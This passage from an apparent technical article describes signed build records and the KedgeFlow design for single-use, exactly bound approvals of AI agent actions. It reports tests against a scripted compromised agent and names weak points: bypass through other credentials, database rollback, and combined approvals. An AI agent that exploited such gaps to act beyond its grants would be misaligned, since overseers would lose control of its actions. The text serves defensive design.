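1. The build service fetches the approved commit and builds an image.
2. The service records the commit, the build instructions and the image's hash.
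3. It signs the record with a key that the code being built can't read.
4. Before deployment, a gate computes the image's hash, finds the matching record and checks the signature.
5. The gate also checks that the record names the right repository, an approved commit and a trusted build service.

This would stop someone from replacing the image after the build, but it relies on a trustworthy build service. SolarWinds' compromised build system could have signed a record that listed the right commit for a product with a back door. A company could reduce this risk by building the same commit on two independent systems and comparing the results, as long as the build is repeatable.

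### Approvals that work once

A hash identifies a piece of code, but an approval must also specify the target and how many times the action may happen. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes three ways this can go wrong. An agent with approval to drain a test machine (take it out of service) might use that approval on a production database. Two tasks might use the same approval at once. Or a reply might get lost, so the agent repeats an action that has already happened.

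KedgeFlow, published in October 2026, is a design for preventing all three. Suppose an agent asks to drain machine 7, whose record is at version 12:

1. The system freezes the request, including the machine and its expected version.
2. A policy check outside the agent decides whether to approve it. If the text of the request says that somebody has already approved it, the check ignores this.
3. The system issues a grant, which is a signed permission for that caller, action, machine and version. The grant has an expiry time and refers to an allowance that works once.
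4. The agent sends the request and the grant to a gateway, which refuses the request if any detail differs.
5. The gateway marks the allowance as used in a shared database.
6. The gateway obtains a credential for the machine and confirms that the policy still permits the action.
7. The gateway sends the request. The target drains the machine only if its record is still at version 12.

The fifth step prevents two gateways from both accepting the grant. The database checks that the allowance is unused and marks it as used in a single transaction. No other request can come between the check and the change, so only one of two simultaneous requests can use the allowance. A replacement grant refers to the same allowance, so reissuing a grant does not permit a second use. This protection depends on nobody restoring the database from an old backup, which could make a used allowance available again.

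If the gateway sends the request but gets no reply, it records the outcome as unknown and does not restore the allowance. Before requesting a new approval, somebody has to find out whether the target drained the machine. This is inconvenient when nothing happened, and even a failure to obtain the credential in the sixth step uses up the allowance. But repeating an action such as a payment without checking is worse if the first attempt succeeded.

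He and Yu tested the allowances by having either 32 or 128 clients compete for each one. They ran the test with 1, 8 and 32 allowances at each client count, for a total of 6,560 attempts to claim 82 allowances. Exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance, and the database refused the other 6,478.

In a separate test, 32 copies of a request reached the gateway at the same time, and the simulated target made the change only once. When the target made a change but its reply failed, the gateway refused the agent's second attempt. It also refused requests in which the agent had changed the specified machine or another detail after approval, and those refusals did not use up the allowance.

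These are good results for the mechanism, but He and Yu ran everything on one workstation with a simulated target. A script stood in for the compromised agent, so the tests do not measure how often attacks on a real model would succeed. They also did not test what happens if the database or the gateway crashes. The guarantee holds only if every route to the target passes through a gateway, because an agent with another working credential could bypass the system.

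### An exact approval can still be a mistake

In another of He and Yu's tests, a deliberately permissive policy approved a harmful request. The grant was valid, the request matched it in every detail, and the simulated target made the change. Exact binding ensures that the request that runs is the one that was approved, but it doesn't prevent a bad approval.

Two sensible approvals can also combine to produce a bad result. In an example from He and Yu, a service runs on three machines and needs at least two. One agent gets approval to drain the first machine, and another to drain the second. Either action would be safe alone, but together they leave the service with only one machine, even though each agent uses its own grant exactly once and changes nothing in its request. To prevent this, the system would have to reserve capacity across requests, which KedgeFlow doesn't yet do.

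Scripts are even harder to approve. A reviewer can understand a whole drain request from the machine's name and version. A grant for run-job could fix every character of the script, but the script's targets can still be determined when it runs. If a reviewer approves the script on Monday, when it would delete three old log files, that approval also covers whatever the same script would delete on Tuesday.
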